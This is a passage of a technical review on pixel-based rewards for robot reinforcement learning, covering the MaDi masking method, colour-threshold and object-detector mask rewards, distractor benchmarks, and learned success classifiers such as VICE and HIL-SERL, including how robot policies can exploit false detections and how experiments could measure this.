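MaDi builds on a learning program called soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts the return that will follow from an action, and the actor learns to favour actions with a high predicted return. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the program trains the critic to reduce

error = (predicted return now − reward − γ · predicted return one step later)²

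MaDi, short for Masking Distractions, adds a third network, the Masker, to the actor and critic. The Masker has about 10,000 parameters, which increases the total by 0.2%. For every pixel in a frame, it outputs a number between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the pixel's colour values by that number before the actor and critic receive the frame, so 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and 0 turns it black. The Masker learns only by reducing the critic's error, without labels showing which pixels matter. It is separate from the colour-threshold mask that gives the reward.

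If the Masker darkens the red circle, the image no longer shows how close the arm is to it, and the critic predicts the return badly. Training reduces this error by making the circle visible again, but it does little to make the Masker darken a plain wall, because the critic can easily learn to ignore something that never changes. MaDi therefore also uses random overlays, a technique from *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020). The program blends stored frames half and half with photographs from a large collection of scenes, but keeps each frame's original reward. A background pixel then has a different colour each time the program reuses the frame, while the return stays the same. Darkening the pixel removes variation that would otherwise disturb the critic's predictions.

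In simulated tests, the Masker raised scores much more when combined with these overlays. Grooten and colleagues used six control tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000, and covered the whole background with videos. SAC averaged 175, and adding the Masker without overlays raised this only to 183. SVEA, which uses overlays but has no Masker, averaged 481, while MaDi, which adds the Masker to SVEA, averaged 664. Another masking method, SGQN, averaged 626 and did significantly better than MaDi on two of the six tasks, but it adds about 1.6 million parameters.

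### Five videos on the monitor

On the real UR5, Grooten and colleagues compared MaDi with SAC, SVEA and RAD, which crops the images at random. They trained each program with five random seeds, each time on the white screen for 100,000 steps, or about 2.5 hours. After every 4,500 steps, they tested the current policy in 10 episodes, two with each of five videos that were never used in training.

The table gives the average reward per step in the last tenth of an episode, out of a maximum of 4.

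| Program | White screen | Videos | Share of reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.38 | 0.32 | 23% |
| RAD | 1.32 | 0.24 | 18% |
| SVEA | 1.18 | 0.47 | 40% |
| MaDi | 1.95 | 0.74 | 38% |

MaDi earned the most reward in both conditions. But SVEA kept about the same share of its reward as MaDi when the videos played, so MaDi led SVEA by roughly the same proportion as on the white screen. SVEA's white-screen result is uncertain, at 1.18 ± 0.37. The comparison is clearer evidence for the random overlays, which both programs use, than for the Masker.

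MaDi's 0.74 equals about 13 fully weighted red pixels, compared with 35 on the white screen. If the circle was equally well centred in both cases, the camera was typically about 1.6 times as far away. Grooten and colleagues watched the arm and attribute most of the drop to slower movement. SAC and RAD rarely completed the task with a video playing, while MaDi often got close to the best possible position by the end of the episode. The Masker dimmed less of the image than in simulation, perhaps because seeing the whole screen helps the arm find its way.

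MaDi also did best with the videos under the sparse +1 reward described earlier. But in preliminary experiments, training on the videos from the start didn't work for any of the programs, on the robot or in simulation. Grooten and colleagues think a program needs some clean images to learn an adequate policy before learning to handle distractions. This limits the method in a room where nobody can clear the background first.

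### Why the videos contain no strong red

The video tests also used the colour rule to compute rewards, so a red patch in a video could have raised the score of an arm that never approached the circle. If red covered 1% of the image with an average weight of 0.5, the arm would receive the maximum reward of 4 per step, more than five times what MaDi earned.

*MaDi* explains in an appendix that the researchers avoided this by adjusting the RGB thresholds to make the rule robust against the videos and by selecting videos without strong red. They left it to future work to test whether MaDi can pick out the circle when irrelevant pixels are also red, and they note that this would require a different reward setup.

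These precautions make sense for a test of the policy, but they also mean that people fitted the reward detector to the test backgrounds by hand. The appendix gives neither the adjusted thresholds nor the number of red pixels the rule finds in the videos without the circle. RAD's reward of 0.24 equals about four fully weighted pixels, so a few stray pixels could account for much of it.

A red video would have distorted the measurements but not affected what the arm learned, because the videos played only in tests, not during training.

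### When a background pixel is a distraction

*MaDi* formally defines a distraction. Let s be the frames the policy receives, π*(a|s) the probability that the best policy takes action a, and Q*(s, a) the return if the robot takes action a and then follows that policy. A pixel in s is a distraction if changing only its colour never changes π*(a|s) or Q*(s, a) for any action a.

Both quantities depend on the reward function. If the reward is minus the distance between the camera and the circle, a pixel of bare wall near the middle of the image can turn red without affecting either quantity, so it is a distraction. If the reward counts red pixels, turning the same pixel red can raise the reward by up to 0.056. This changes Q*, so the pixel doesn't meet the definition of a distraction, although it has nothing to do with reaching the circle.

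The definition tests one pixel at a time, so it can miss the effect of a larger patch. Suppose an episode ends when more than 216 pixels are red, and a red mug fills 300. Changing one mug pixel leaves 299 red pixels, so the episode still ends. Each mug pixel therefore counts as a distraction, even though the mug as a whole ends the episode.

A red-pixel reward also affects what the Masker learns. Suppose the circle is out of view, half the frames show a mug and earn 4, and the other half show bare wall and earn 0. Ignoring later rewards, if the Masker hides the mug, the critic's best prediction is 2 for every frame, which gives a squared error of 4. If the mug is visible, the error can fall to 0. Training therefore keeps the mug visible for the same reason it keeps the circle visible. The random overlays don't prevent this, because each blended copy of a mug frame still carries the recorded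 reward of 4.

A strip of red tape that is always in view has a different effect because, below the cap, it adds a constant amount to the reward. The critic can learn this amount without the tape in its input, so the Masker can hide the tape.

Training a policy to keep working when irrelevant parts of its images change doesn't stop those parts from changing the reward the detector gives. It can even make behaviour learned from the detector's errors more persistent. For example, an arm trained using MaDi with a red mug in view might learn to find the mug against almost any background.

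Passing the Masker's output to the reward detector wouldn't solve the problem either, because the Masker would then influence the reward it learns from. If it turned every image black, the reward would always be 0 and the critic could predict it perfectly.

*DeGuV* (2025), a related method that uses depth to guide the masking, relies on the same condition. The paper states that distractions leave the best achievable return unchanged, so reducing the critic's error also teaches the network to mask them. This reasoning holds only if the distractions also leave the reward unchanged.

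### Simulators that never look at the picture

Most simulated benchmarks meet this condition automatically. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) defines the reward as a function of the simulated physical state and the action. In the reaching task, for example, the reward is 1 when the tip of the arm is inside the target. Optional software gives the learning program images instead of the usual position and speed measurements, but it doesn't change how the simulator computes the reward.

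*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) builds on these tasks. Its software changes the colours, camera position and background before the simulator draws each image, but does not change the physics. A background in exactly the target's colour would therefore make the task harder to see without earning the robot any reward. The changes can still make the policy perform much worse. When Stone and colleagues blended unfamiliar video backgrounds into the images, the best programs lost half their score before the videos made up 10% of the blend.

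Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark trains programs on a fixed background and tests them with random colours or videos. Hansen and Wang also made a simulated task that seems well suited to a colour reward, in which an arm pushes a yellow cube onto a red disc. The reward is 1 per step while the cube is on the disc, with a small penalty for the distance between them. In tests with video backgrounds and changes to the camera, lighting and textures, SAC's return fell from 14.5 to 0.9, while their best method's fell from 21.3 to 13.9. Red in the videos couldn't affect this reward, which depends on the distance between cube and disc, so the drops came only from the policies' behaviour.

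A simulated reward can depend on colour without being affected by background colours. In a task used in *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a robot presses a button to turn a TV green while videos, flicker and camera shake disturb the images. The reward depends on how green the TV is, so green elsewhere in the scene shouldn't count.

These benchmarks also leave out the robot's control over what it sees. Stone and colleagues define distractions as things the robot can't affect. A red chair in a laboratory doesn't fit that definition when the camera is on the robot's wrist, because the robot can bring the chair into view by moving its arm.

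### Recent work on distractors

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 still tests policies rather than rewards. *VIGOR* (2026) uses seven types of distraction, including background colours and videos, and *StarWM* (2026) plays videos that advance whatever the robot does. Both include DeepMind Control tasks. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) surrounds a simulated arm with objects similar in shape and colour to the target, but bases the reward on distances. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) trains on black backgrounds and then adds other colours, including red. It also tests policies with copies of the agent that were absent from training. In one test, success fell from 90% on a black background to 1% on a noisy one.

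The highest average score on the Distracting Control Suite comes from Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Their program, VIBES, averaged 701 on six tasks, against 599 for the best earlier method. It compresses what the robot has seen into a short list of numbers and trains that list to predict the reward and the next list. The list's limited space encourages the program to discard everything else. On a reaching task with a random goal position, VIBES scored 930, while no earlier method scored above 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that other programs often lose track of the goal because the robot's actions don't move it.

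The same principle would preserve a red mug under a red-pixel reward, because views with and without the mug earn different rewards. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that what the program keeps depends on a single reward function, and that it has to relearn what to keep when the reward changes. They tested it only in simulation.

In three other studies from 2026, distractors can affect the score itself. *CIG* (2026) describes a simulated puzzle in which pressing a button gives the robot a random new appearance. Some exploration methods reward a program for images it can't predict, so the program could keep earning reward by pressing the button without exploring the puzzle.

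Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, added moving distractors that resemble the target. Their programs predict where possible action sequences will lead and choose the sequence that ends closest to a goal image. The programs measure closeness between versions of the images compressed by a neural network, so distractors can change a plan's score. With eight distractors, the existing programs kept 42.0% of their original success rate on average, even after training with that many distractors. A version that also received a written description of the task kept 83.8%. The distractors had different colours from the target, so colour could still help to tell them apart.

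### A nearly red decoy

The closest published experiment to a red mug in the UR5 task uses a learned reward instead of a colour threshold. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms with Robometer, a neural network that takes eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot carried out a written instruction. In one task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was almost red. The researchers checked the simulator's state to see which cube the arm had stacked, so their measure of success didn't depend on Robometer.

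With the target in one position and the decoy in the other, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two cubes, training eliminated decoy stacks. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. With a blue decoy, its scores depended more on which cube the arm had stacked than on where that cube came from. The similar colours of the target and the original decoy seem to have made them hard to distinguish, so the higher scores for one position determined which cube the arm learned to stack.

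Luo and colleagues predicted these results before training by scoring attempts from the starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations but not from Robometer's rewards. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. In the failing arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks averaged 0.55.

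A rising success rate can hide this kind of failure. In a second task, the arm had to open the middle drawer of three-dimensional furniture with another drawer above it. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Most of the starting policy's attempts had achieved little and scored badly, so training replaced some of these attempts with successes and others with wrong-drawer failures. On a real Franka arm, policies trained in simulation with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials. The starting policy did so in 8.3% of trials, and policies trained with a correct reward did so in 10.0%.

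Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by moving every object not named in the instruction back to its original place in the simulator, then scoring the redrawn images. The arm then stopped stacking the decoy, and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%. This repair wouldn't help with a red mug, which earns reward by being in view rather than by moving. The program would have to remove the mug from the images.

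### An experiment with red distractors

None of these studies both trains a robot with a red-pixel reward while other red objects are in view and measures success without using colour. The UR5 task would need few changes for such an experiment. The monitor could show the usual red circle at a random position and a red square that stays in one place. The shapes must differ so that a policy can distinguish the target. The distance from the camera to the circle, calculated from the circle's known position and the arm's joint angles, would measure success in every condition.

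Four conditions would separate problems with the policy from problems with the reward.

| Distractor | Reward during training | What the distractor can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| None | Red pixels | Nothing |
| Blue square | Red pixels | The policy's images |
| Red square | Distance to the circle | The policy's images |
| Red square | Red pixels | The policy's images and the reward |

If the arm reaches the circle in the first three conditions but goes to the square in the last, the reward is causing the error. If it also fails with the distance reward, the policy may have trouble telling the two red shapes apart. Testing SAC and MaDi in all four conditions, with five seeds each, would take 40 runs and about 100 hours of training.

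The size of the square also matters. On the white screen, the trained SAC policy earned the equivalent of about 25 fully weighted red pixels per step. A square that never contributes more than 10 might make little difference, but one that contributes 72 would give the maximum reward without the circle. The arm might also stop between the shapes and keep both in view. Because the return alone would not show this, it would help to record the distance to each shape.

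MaDi's masks would give a second kind of evidence. The distance reward would favour masks that dim the square, while the red-pixel reward would favour masks that leave it bright. The difference could be small, since the masks on the real UR5 were already subtle.

Before the long runs, the researchers could adapt the check that Luo and colleagues used. A partly trained arm could make 120 attempts in about 18 minutes, including resets. The researchers would sort the attempts by whether the camera ended near the circle, the square or neither, and average the red-pixel reward for each group. If the attempts that ended near the square scored above the overall average, further training would probably make such attempts more common.

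## Masks from pretrained object detectors

A neural network that has learned what blocks and mugs look like can often tell a red block from a red mug, which a colour threshold can't do. Shahriar and colleagues kept a pixel-counting reward like Yuan and Mahmood's but used an object detector to make the mask. A person names the target, the detector draws a box around it in each camera image, and the program fills that box with ones to form the mask.

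The aim was to train one policy that could reach for any object on a table, with a new target in each episode. Researchers call this goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. The mask shows the policy where the target is but not what it looks like, so a robot that has learned to reach for an apple can reach for a banana in the same way.

### Detecting objects by name

An ordinary detector recognises a fixed list of classes. It proposes regions that may contain an object, describes each region by a list of numbers f, and multiplies f by a table of learned weights W with one row per class:

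s = W f

The result s contains one score per class. Adding a class normally means drawing boxes on new images and training the detector again.

An open-vocabulary detector also accepts class names that had no boxes in its training data. *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision* (Zhou, Girdhar and colleagues, 2022) explains the basic method, which replaces the rows of W with numbers computed from the class names. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, turns a name such as "pear" into a row, so adding a class requires only its name.

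Their detector, Detic, learns to locate objects from bounding boxes and learns more class names from whole-image labels, which cover far more classes. The detection dataset LVIS has boxes for about 1,200 classes, while ImageNet has image labels for 21,000. If an image has the label "pear" but no box, the training program assigns the label to the largest proposed region. This crude rule worked better than choosing the region with the highest "pear" score, because a partly trained detector scores rare classes badly.

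*Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2023) combines words and images at an earlier stage. Its detector compares the words with features from more than 10,000 places in the image and keeps the 900 best matches. It refines these into boxes and scores every box against every word. The input can therefore be a description, such as "apple on the right", as well as a name.

Grounding DINO selects 900 candidates even if the object is absent, so only a minimum score prevents it from returning a false box. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes produces false positives, which they call hallucination. The detector also has trouble with descriptions that single out one of several similar objects. On RefCOCO, a test of such descriptions, the smaller version chose the right object about 50% of the time without training on this kind of data and 89% with it. Including the target's colour in the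 description could also bring back the confusion between objects of the same colour, because if a program accepts a box when one word matches well, "red block" could select a red mug.

### What a wrong box is worth

The reward follows the curve given earlier, 2/(1 + e^(−10R)) − 1, where R is the masked share of the image. A real target covering 2% of the image gives a reward of about 0.10, while a false mask covering 20% gives about 0.76, more than seven times as much. In a 160 by 90 image, a single wrong box of 72 by 40 pixels covers 20%.

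Boxes also distort the reward even when the detector finds the right object. Suppose a thin bar measures 60 by 10 pixels in the image. When the bar is horizontal, its box covers 600 pixels and gives a reward of 0.21. If the arm turns the camera by 45 degrees, the box grows to about 2,450 pixels and the reward rises to 0.69, although the arm is no closer to the bar. An exact outline would avoid this. Shahriar and colleagues list the use of boxes among their system's limitations.

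With the mask reward, they also subtract 1 at every step, so the arm can't build up a positive total by lingering near the target. The table shows the effect over a 100-step episode, ignoring the discount. The last row assumes an average mask reward of 0.3 on the way to the target and an arrival bonus of 5, which they used in their simulated distance-reward experiments.

| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
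| Detects nothing for 100 steps | −100 |
| Keeps the real target at 2% of the image | −90 |
| Keeps a false box at 20% | −24 |
| Keeps a false box at 30% | −9 |
| Reaches the target after 30 steps | −16 |

Reaching the target scores higher than the 20% box but lower than the 30% box, and the two scores are equal at about 24%. An untrained arm may favour even smaller false boxes because it hasn't yet learned to reach the target. It can raise its score from −90 to −24 by holding the camera where the false box appears.

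### Simulated results with correct masks

In simulation, the program can draw the mask without a detector. Shahriar and colleagues trained simulated Franka and UR10e arms with 15 everyday objects and kept five more for testing. In each episode, three to five objects were on the table, and the arm had 150 steps to reach one of them.

In the main reaching experiment, the mask was only an input to the policy, and the reward came from the distance to the target. Policies given the mask reached 99.9% of both familiar and new objects. Those given the target's three-dimensional position reached about 99%, while those given a code number, a CLIP description or a close-up photograph of the target learned poorly. The 99.9% success rate is strong evidence that a mask is a good way to show a policy its target, but the experiment didn't test a reward computed from the mask.

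In a separate experiment, all the policies received masks as input, but some learned from the distance reward and others from the mask reward. The two rewards have different scales, so the researchers compared the policies by their average number of steps per episode. Policies trained with the mask reward did about as well as those trained with the distance reward, and training was more stable with the mask reward.

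### Rewards only between the gripper fingers

Picking up an object requires the gripper to line up with it. For this task, Shahriar and colleagues marked the part of the image between the gripper's fingers, where the target should appear just before a good grasp. The arm received the mask reward only if the target's mask was inside this region. The full reward is

R_pick = −1.1 + R_reach + R_contact + R_lift + R_goal

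R_reach is the mask reward, which stops once both fingers touch the target. The first such contact earns 10 and later ones earn 0.1. R_lift rises as the object nears the required height, and R_goal is a one-time bonus of 10 for reaching that height. Since R_reach can't exceed 1, an arm that only keeps the target in the region loses at least 0.1 per step.

After a million training steps, nine of eleven runs with mask input and mask reward had a pick-up success rate above 90%. Only two of eleven did when the policy received the target's position and learned from a distance reward. Shahriar and colleagues credit the region marked by the mask with guiding the arm to a good grasping position. Both systems used the same touch information but differed in input and reward, so these counts don't measure how much the region alone contributed.

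The region also prevents the arm from earning reward for a false mask at the edge of the image. But the arm can line up its fingers with a mug as easily as with the target. The later rewards offer more protection in simulation, where the program knows which object the fingers are touching, although an ordinary touch sensor would respond to the mug too.

### Two detectors on a real Franka arm

Shahriar and colleagues then trained a physical Franka arm from scratch, using the detector's mask as both policy input and reward. A red block, a baseball, an artificial pear and a pair of eyeglasses stayed in fixed positions on a table, and the program chose one at random as the target. Each episode ended after 100 steps or when the arm came within 13 centimetres of the target. Training lasted 100,000 steps.

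With Detic, the arm learned to reach the objects within 60,000 steps, or about 2.6 hours of movement at 157 milliseconds per step. It completed 3,328 episodes during training, averaging 30 steps each. The trained arm also followed a plastic banana that a person moved with a stick, although it had trained only on stationary objects and never on a banana.

With Grounding DINO, the arm didn't learn to reach the targets. Shahriar and colleagues report severe false detections and say the arm tried to exploit the resulting rewards. It completed exactly 1,000 episodes in 100,000 steps, so every episode ran to the 100-step time limit.

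This is the clearest case so far of a real arm pursuing false target pixels under a mask-size reward. However, the researchers don't say which objects Grounding DINO mistook for the target or how large the false boxes were, and they leave the effect of mask errors for future study. They could have compared the detectors beforehand with the target-free check described earlier, by removing the pear from the table and prompting both detectors with "pear".

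The policy also received the false masks as input, which could have prevented it from learning even with a correct reward. An earlier simulation study by some of the same researchers shows how much this can harm learning.

### Why Grounding DINO worked on the UR10e

Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, trained a simulated UR10e arm to grasp objects. They used a distance reward, so a false mask could mislead the policy but couldn't produce reward. When Grounding DINO supplied the masks during both training and testing, the arm grasped 21% of familiar objects. A policy trained on correct masks grasped 90% when tested with Grounding DINO's masks.

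The detector still caused problems for the better policy, whose success rate on unfamiliar objects fell from 82% when the target was alone to 67% when two other objects were present. Wang and colleagues found that extra objects make false masks more likely, and that detection gets worse when the object is only partly in view or the camera's angle or distance changes.

Shahriar and colleagues used the more successful arrangement on a physical UR10e arm. They trained the policy in simulation with correct masks and blended the simulated images with pictures from real robot tasks, which they found essential for transfer to the real arm. Grounding DINO supplied masks only after training. The arm came within 15 centimetres of the target in 96% of trials with familiar objects and 92% with each of two sets that included new ones. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, so the 95% confidence interval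 for the 92% result is roughly 74% to 99%.

| Robot | Masks during training | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated UR10e | Correct | Distance | 90% grasping with Grounding DINO |
| Simulated UR10e | Grounding DINO | Distance | 21% grasping with Grounding DINO |
| Real UR10e | Correct, in simulation | From the simulator | 92–96% reaching with Grounding DINO |
| Real Franka | Grounding DINO | Mask size | Didn't learn |
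| Real Franka | Detic | Mask size | Learned within 60,000 steps |

After training, the detector's errors no longer change the policy. A false box may send the arm the wrong way for one step, but the policy can usually correct the movement using the next image. The policy also tends to keep the target in view as the arm approaches, which makes detection easier.

An untrained arm points its camera at the edge of the table, its own gripper and half-visible objects. If the detector draws a few large false boxes in those views, they would hardly affect a finished policy, but an arm still learning from the mask reward can learn to point its camera at them, as it could with the red mug.

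The two physical experiments also used different arms, cameras, objects and learning algorithms, so they aren't a controlled comparison. Repeating the Franka run with Grounding DINO's masks as input and a distance reward would show how much of the failure came from the reward.

### SAM 3 and absent targets

Newer models make fewer of these errors. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) describes Meta's third Segment Anything Model, which takes a short phrase and returns the outline of every matching object. Computing the reward from this outline removes most of the reward that the arm could gain by rotating the camera around a thin object.

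SAM 3 also computes a separate presence score, which estimates whether the named object is anywhere in the image, and multiplies it by each candidate's own score. If a patch of table looks enough like a pear to score 0.9, but the presence score is only 0.1, the final score is 0.09. A program that requires at least 0.5 would reject the patch.

The training data included "hard negatives", phrases for things that are absent from an image but easy to confuse with something in it. In one comparison, adding 30 of these per image raised the score for judging whether an object was present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, but hardly changed the accuracy of the outlines. A detector can therefore locate objects well but be bad at recognising when they are absent, and a mask reward depends on both abilities.

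On a benchmark that combines the two, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 3.3 for the smaller Grounding DINO and 72.8 for people. SAM 3 is therefore a better starting point for a reward, but a fixed set of test images can miss errors that a robot arm would find while learning.

SAM 3 still makes some errors that matter for robots. *Flow as Flow* (2026) reports that when prompted with "end-effector", the gripper or tool at the end of the arm, SAM 3 outlined the visible part of the whole arm. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that the presence score can suppress camouflaged objects even when another part of the model has located them. So although the presence score reduces false positives, it could cause SAM 3 to miss an object against a background of the same colour, such as a red block on a red cloth, and the robot might then earn no reward.

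People can correct SAM 3 by drawing boxes around examples. If it mistakes a mug for the target, they can mark the mug as a negative example, and the model will also suppress similar objects. In simulated correction sessions, three example boxes raised the benchmark score by 21.6 points over text alone. But if two identical pears are on the table and only one is the target, the mask for "pear" will include both.

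### Tracking one of several lookalikes

A tracker can distinguish identical objects by following one from frame to frame. SAM 2, the previous model in the series, starts from an object a person marks in the first frame. It compares each new frame with the first and the six most recent frames, then generates three masks and keeps the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

In *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025) identify nearby objects that resemble the target as a major cause of tracking failures. The tracker often switches permanently to the wrong object when the target leaves the picture and returns. With a wrist camera, the target can leave the picture whenever the arm turns away. SAM 2 stores every frame, including those without the target, so at 40 milliseconds per frame, its six recent memories contain no target about a quarter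 of a second after it disappears.

Just before SAM 2 fails, one of the two masks it rejected often covers the lookalike. Videnović and colleagues use this as a warning and save the frame, in which the chosen mask still covers only the target. They also stop storing frames in which the target is missing. Their version beat SAM 2.1 on all 13 benchmarks they used, without further training.

A tracker has an extra weakness as a reward source, because one mistake can affect every later step. If it switches from the target to the mug, the arm earns reward for approaching the mug until the episode ends. The arm might learn to cause the switch by turning away from the target and back towards the mug. Someone or something also has to mark the target again at the start of each episode, which would have meant marking it 3,328 times in the Franka run with Detic.

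### Speed and delayed rewards

Detectors and trackers are much slower than a colour threshold. Each step took 157 milliseconds with Detic and 168 with Grounding DINO on the Franka, about four times as long as in the UR5 task. *MobileH2R* (2025), a study of robots that take objects from people, reports 6 to 8 frames per second for SAM 2 on a powerful desktop graphics card. In *Object-Centric Mobile Manipulation through SAM2-Guided Perception and Imitation Learning* (2025), SAM 2 ran at about 7 frames per second at most, so the researchers used it only for the first 10 time steps. That wouldn't work for a mask-size reward, which needs a new mask at every step.

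Videnović and colleagues built a faster version by adding their memory module to a smaller tracker. It matched the large SAM 2.1 on several datasets and ran twice as fast. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, an expensive data-centre chip, so it would just fit into a 40-millisecond step.

The reward doesn't always have to be ready before the next action. An algorithm such as SAC learns from stored experience, so a slow detector could score the images later, as long as the policy doesn't need the mask and another sensor detects when the episode ends. If someone found that the detector had labelled the gripper as a pear, the program could correct the stored rewards without the robot repeating its movements.

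## Learned success classifiers and vision-language reward models

An object detector can outline a cloth, but a program can't determine from the outline alone whether the cloth lies smoothly over a box. For such tasks, researchers often train a neural network to classify success from the whole image. A success classifier learns to recognise success at one task from example images, while a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can assess many tasks from written instructions. Neither needs hand-set colour thresholds, but both work from pixels and can come to rely on colour.

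### From a probability to a reward

A success classifier outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an image shows success. The program can give a reward of 1 when p passes a threshold, or it can use

reward = log p

as Singh and colleagues did. An image with p = 0.01 earns −4.6, one with p = 0.1 earns −2.3, and one with p = 0.99 earns −0.01. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore pays as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, which gives the robot some guidance while it is still far from the goal.

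This only works if p rises gradually. A neural network's output often jumps from near 0 to near 1, so Singh and colleagues also trained their classifier on blends of two images. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) explain in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that adding up log p over an episode corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the robot maximises the chance that the goal holds at every step. A designer can instead have the robot maximise the chance that the goal holds at least once. In a simulated running task, the robot's closest approach to the goal was 0.97 with the at-least-once objective and 2.01 with the every-step objective. But the at-least-once objective makes a false positive easier to exploit, because a single image wrongly scored 0.99 is enough, whereas the every-step objective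 requires the robot to keep such images in view.

### How colour becomes a shortcut

Suppose every success image contains a red, round target, and no failure image contains anything red or round. A minimal classifier adds a weight w₁ if it finds red, a weight w₂ if it finds a round outline, and a constant b. It then converts the sum z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If both weights start at zero, training changes them equally, because the two features always occur together. Suppose training stops at w₁ = w₂ = 4 and b = −4.

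| Image | z | p | log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Bare wall | −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 |
| Red mug without a round outline | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The classifier labels every training image correctly, but a robot still gains 3.3 reward per step by turning its camera from the wall to the mug. A real network has far more features, and if red is easier to detect than the shape, the mug may score even higher.

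Experiments with other learned rewards show the same kind of error. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of attempts. Irrelevant features, mistakes in the choices and missing information about the scene all made the error worse. Policies optimised for the faulty rewards moved away from the training data, towards behaviour with a high predicted reward but a low true reward.

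A classifier can also fail to identify colour as the cause of a robot's failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a robot that had learned two ways to pull books from a shelf, each more common with one background colour in its training data. Against a white background, it often pulled the target book out horizontally even when another book was on top, and the top book fell. A method that trained classifiers to separate failed from successful states appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background. Another method traced the failures to particular demonstrations, and rebalancing the training data raised success from 44% to 84%.

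### The robot's own images as negatives

A fixed classifier has no training examples for many of the images a robot's camera can record, so its output on them can be almost anything. Training then pushes the policy toward whichever of those images score highest. Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, keeps training the classifier along with the policy. The designer supplies images of success, and VICE uses the robot's recent images as negative examples.

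If the robot starts looking at the mug to earn reward, mug images enter the training set as failures, which corrects the error. The classifier in the example can no longer give equal weight to red and roundness. Weights of w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 8 would keep the circle at 0.98 and lower the mug to 0.02.

The robot's successes also become negatives, which sounds self-defeating. But those views appear among the designer's examples too. If a view makes up 10% of the examples and 10% of the robot's images, the best estimate for a balanced classifier is p = 0.5. A mug view that makes up 30% of the robot's images and none of the examples gets a value near 0. VICE also accounts for how likely the policy was to choose the action, using

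D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s))

where D is the classifier's output, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and f is a learned score. When training has converged, f estimates the log-probability of success.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random movements. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials when the objective was for the goal to hold at every step.

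| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing, from images and joint angles | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE even beat the true signal in two tasks, probably because that signal was sparse while VICE's score rose as the robot approached the goal. Its main drawback is that it needs many examples. With only a few, the classifier can reject real successes that look different from them, and training then treats the robot's own successes as further evidence that such views are failures.

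### Asking a person about the best-scoring images

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples by having the program ask a person, at fixed intervals, whether the image with the highest p since the last question shows success. This worked better than asking about the images the program was least sure of, as active learning programs often do, because a robot exploits false positives, which are among the images with high p.

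They tested this query method alone, VICE alone and the two combined. In the combined version, the program adds an image to the training set only if the answer is "yes", because VICE already treats the robot's images as negatives. That image may show a kind of success that the original examples missed. The program also recalculates the rewards of stored images with the current classifier, so old false rewards don't remain.

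For each of three tasks on a real Sawyer arm, a person supplied 80 success images and then answered 25 to 75 questions. Training took 90 minutes to 4 hours. The arm received only camera images, without its joint angles. The table lists success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Queries | VICE and queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
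| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, but even that is far above the zeros recorded with the fixed classifier. Answering 25 questions during a 6,200-step run means labelling only 0.4% of the images.

The same questions could reveal a colour threshold's errors, but someone would have to change its limits by hand.

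### HIL-SERL and its successors

A fixed classifier can work well if a person keeps the robot near the intended behaviour. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built around this idea. For each task, an operator steers the robot to collect about 200 success images and 1,000 failure images, which takes about 5 minutes. The classifier trained on these images gives a reward only when it classifies the task as complete.

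These classifiers generally reached over 95% accuracy on evaluation data. But with five failures for every success, always outputting "failure" would be 83% accurate, and a classifier with 95% accuracy could still mistake up to 6% of failures for successes. Where necessary, the researchers collected more images of the cases their classifier got wrong.

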